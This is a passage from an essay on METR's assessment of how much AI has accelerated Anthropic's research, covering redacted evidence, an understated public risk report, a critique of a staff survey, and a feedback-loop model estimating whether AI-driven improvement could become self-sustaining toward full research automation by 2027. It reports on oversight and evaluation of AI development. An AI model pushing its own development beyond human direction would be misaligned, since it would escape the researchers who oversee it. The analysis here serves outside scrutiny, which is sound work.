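Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

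McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". The second reason has some force if acceleration is dangerous, but it also means that a careful company will be least willing to publish the evidence that would best settle the dispute over an intelligence explosion.

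METR's other work on Anthropic shows why outside access is valuable. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speedup from AI, but less than a doubling. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2x and said the true figure was more likely to be lower but could plausibly be above 2x. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3x. METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

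METR had been more critical of the previous report, from February 2026, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to its small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

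METR's most important criticism in that review was that Anthropic's argument had overlooked that AI might speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. Six months later, METR concluded that something like this was probably happening.

Public discoveries offer a check that doesn't depend on a company's cooperation. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate. Such records avoid the problems of staff surveys and test scores, but a simple count gives a minor result as much weight as a major one, and people may find more security flaws because more of them are looking. More discoveries in mathematics also don't necessarily speed up AI development. New algorithms are more relevant, but AI companies have good reason to keep their most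 useful ones secret. METR's note came out before the large mathematical results of that autumn.

### What a doubled pace says about the loop

Suppose that METR is right, and that Anthropic's pace has doubled mainly because of AI. AI systems are then helping to produce better AI systems, which help more in turn. Yet a loop too weak to sustain itself could have the same effect. Imagine that new staff and chips alone would produce one unit of progress a year, and that each unit improves AI enough to bring about another half a unit. The total is:

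1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2

A feedback loop of strength *s*, where *s* is below 1, multiplies the pace of progress by 1 ÷ (1 − *s*), and the pace then stays at that level. A strength of 0.5 would double the pace, and the 0.56 that follows from Cunningham and colleagues' figures would make progress about 2.3 times as fast. But progress would slow down if the supply of staff and chips stopped growing, because AI alone could not make up for that lost growth.

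METR's figures also allow an estimate of the loop's strength. If the pace is 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase above 1, the strength is 0.8 ÷ 2 = 0.4. With the same share, a pace of 1.3 gives 0.18, and a pace of 3 gives 0.53. Naam's estimate that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times as strong implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which agrees only with the bottom of METR's range.

This calculation can't rule out a self-sustaining loop, because it assumes that the pace has settled at its new level and so gives an answer below 1 whatever the data. A loop with a strength above 1 would also double the pace at some point, and then keep raising it. METR's data cover only one year since the change, and METR reports evidence that some growth rates have recently risen further.

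Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates Anthropic's internal figures to a point where Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. This assumes that AI will take over choosing research directions about as fast as it took over coding. The assessment gives little support for that assumption, since the acceleration it measured came mostly from AI helping people who still chose the directions themselves.

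The doubling counts against critics who think an AI system must be able to do the whole job before a loop can have much effect. It also supports the defenders' view that people don't need to know the improvements in advance, since Claude has been helping Anthropic's researchers find them. But it can't show what would happen if those researchers stopped taking part. Later measurements would be more informative if they showed whether the pace kept rising while Anthropic's staff and chips grew no faster than before, and how many of the main improvements came from AI systems working without direction.
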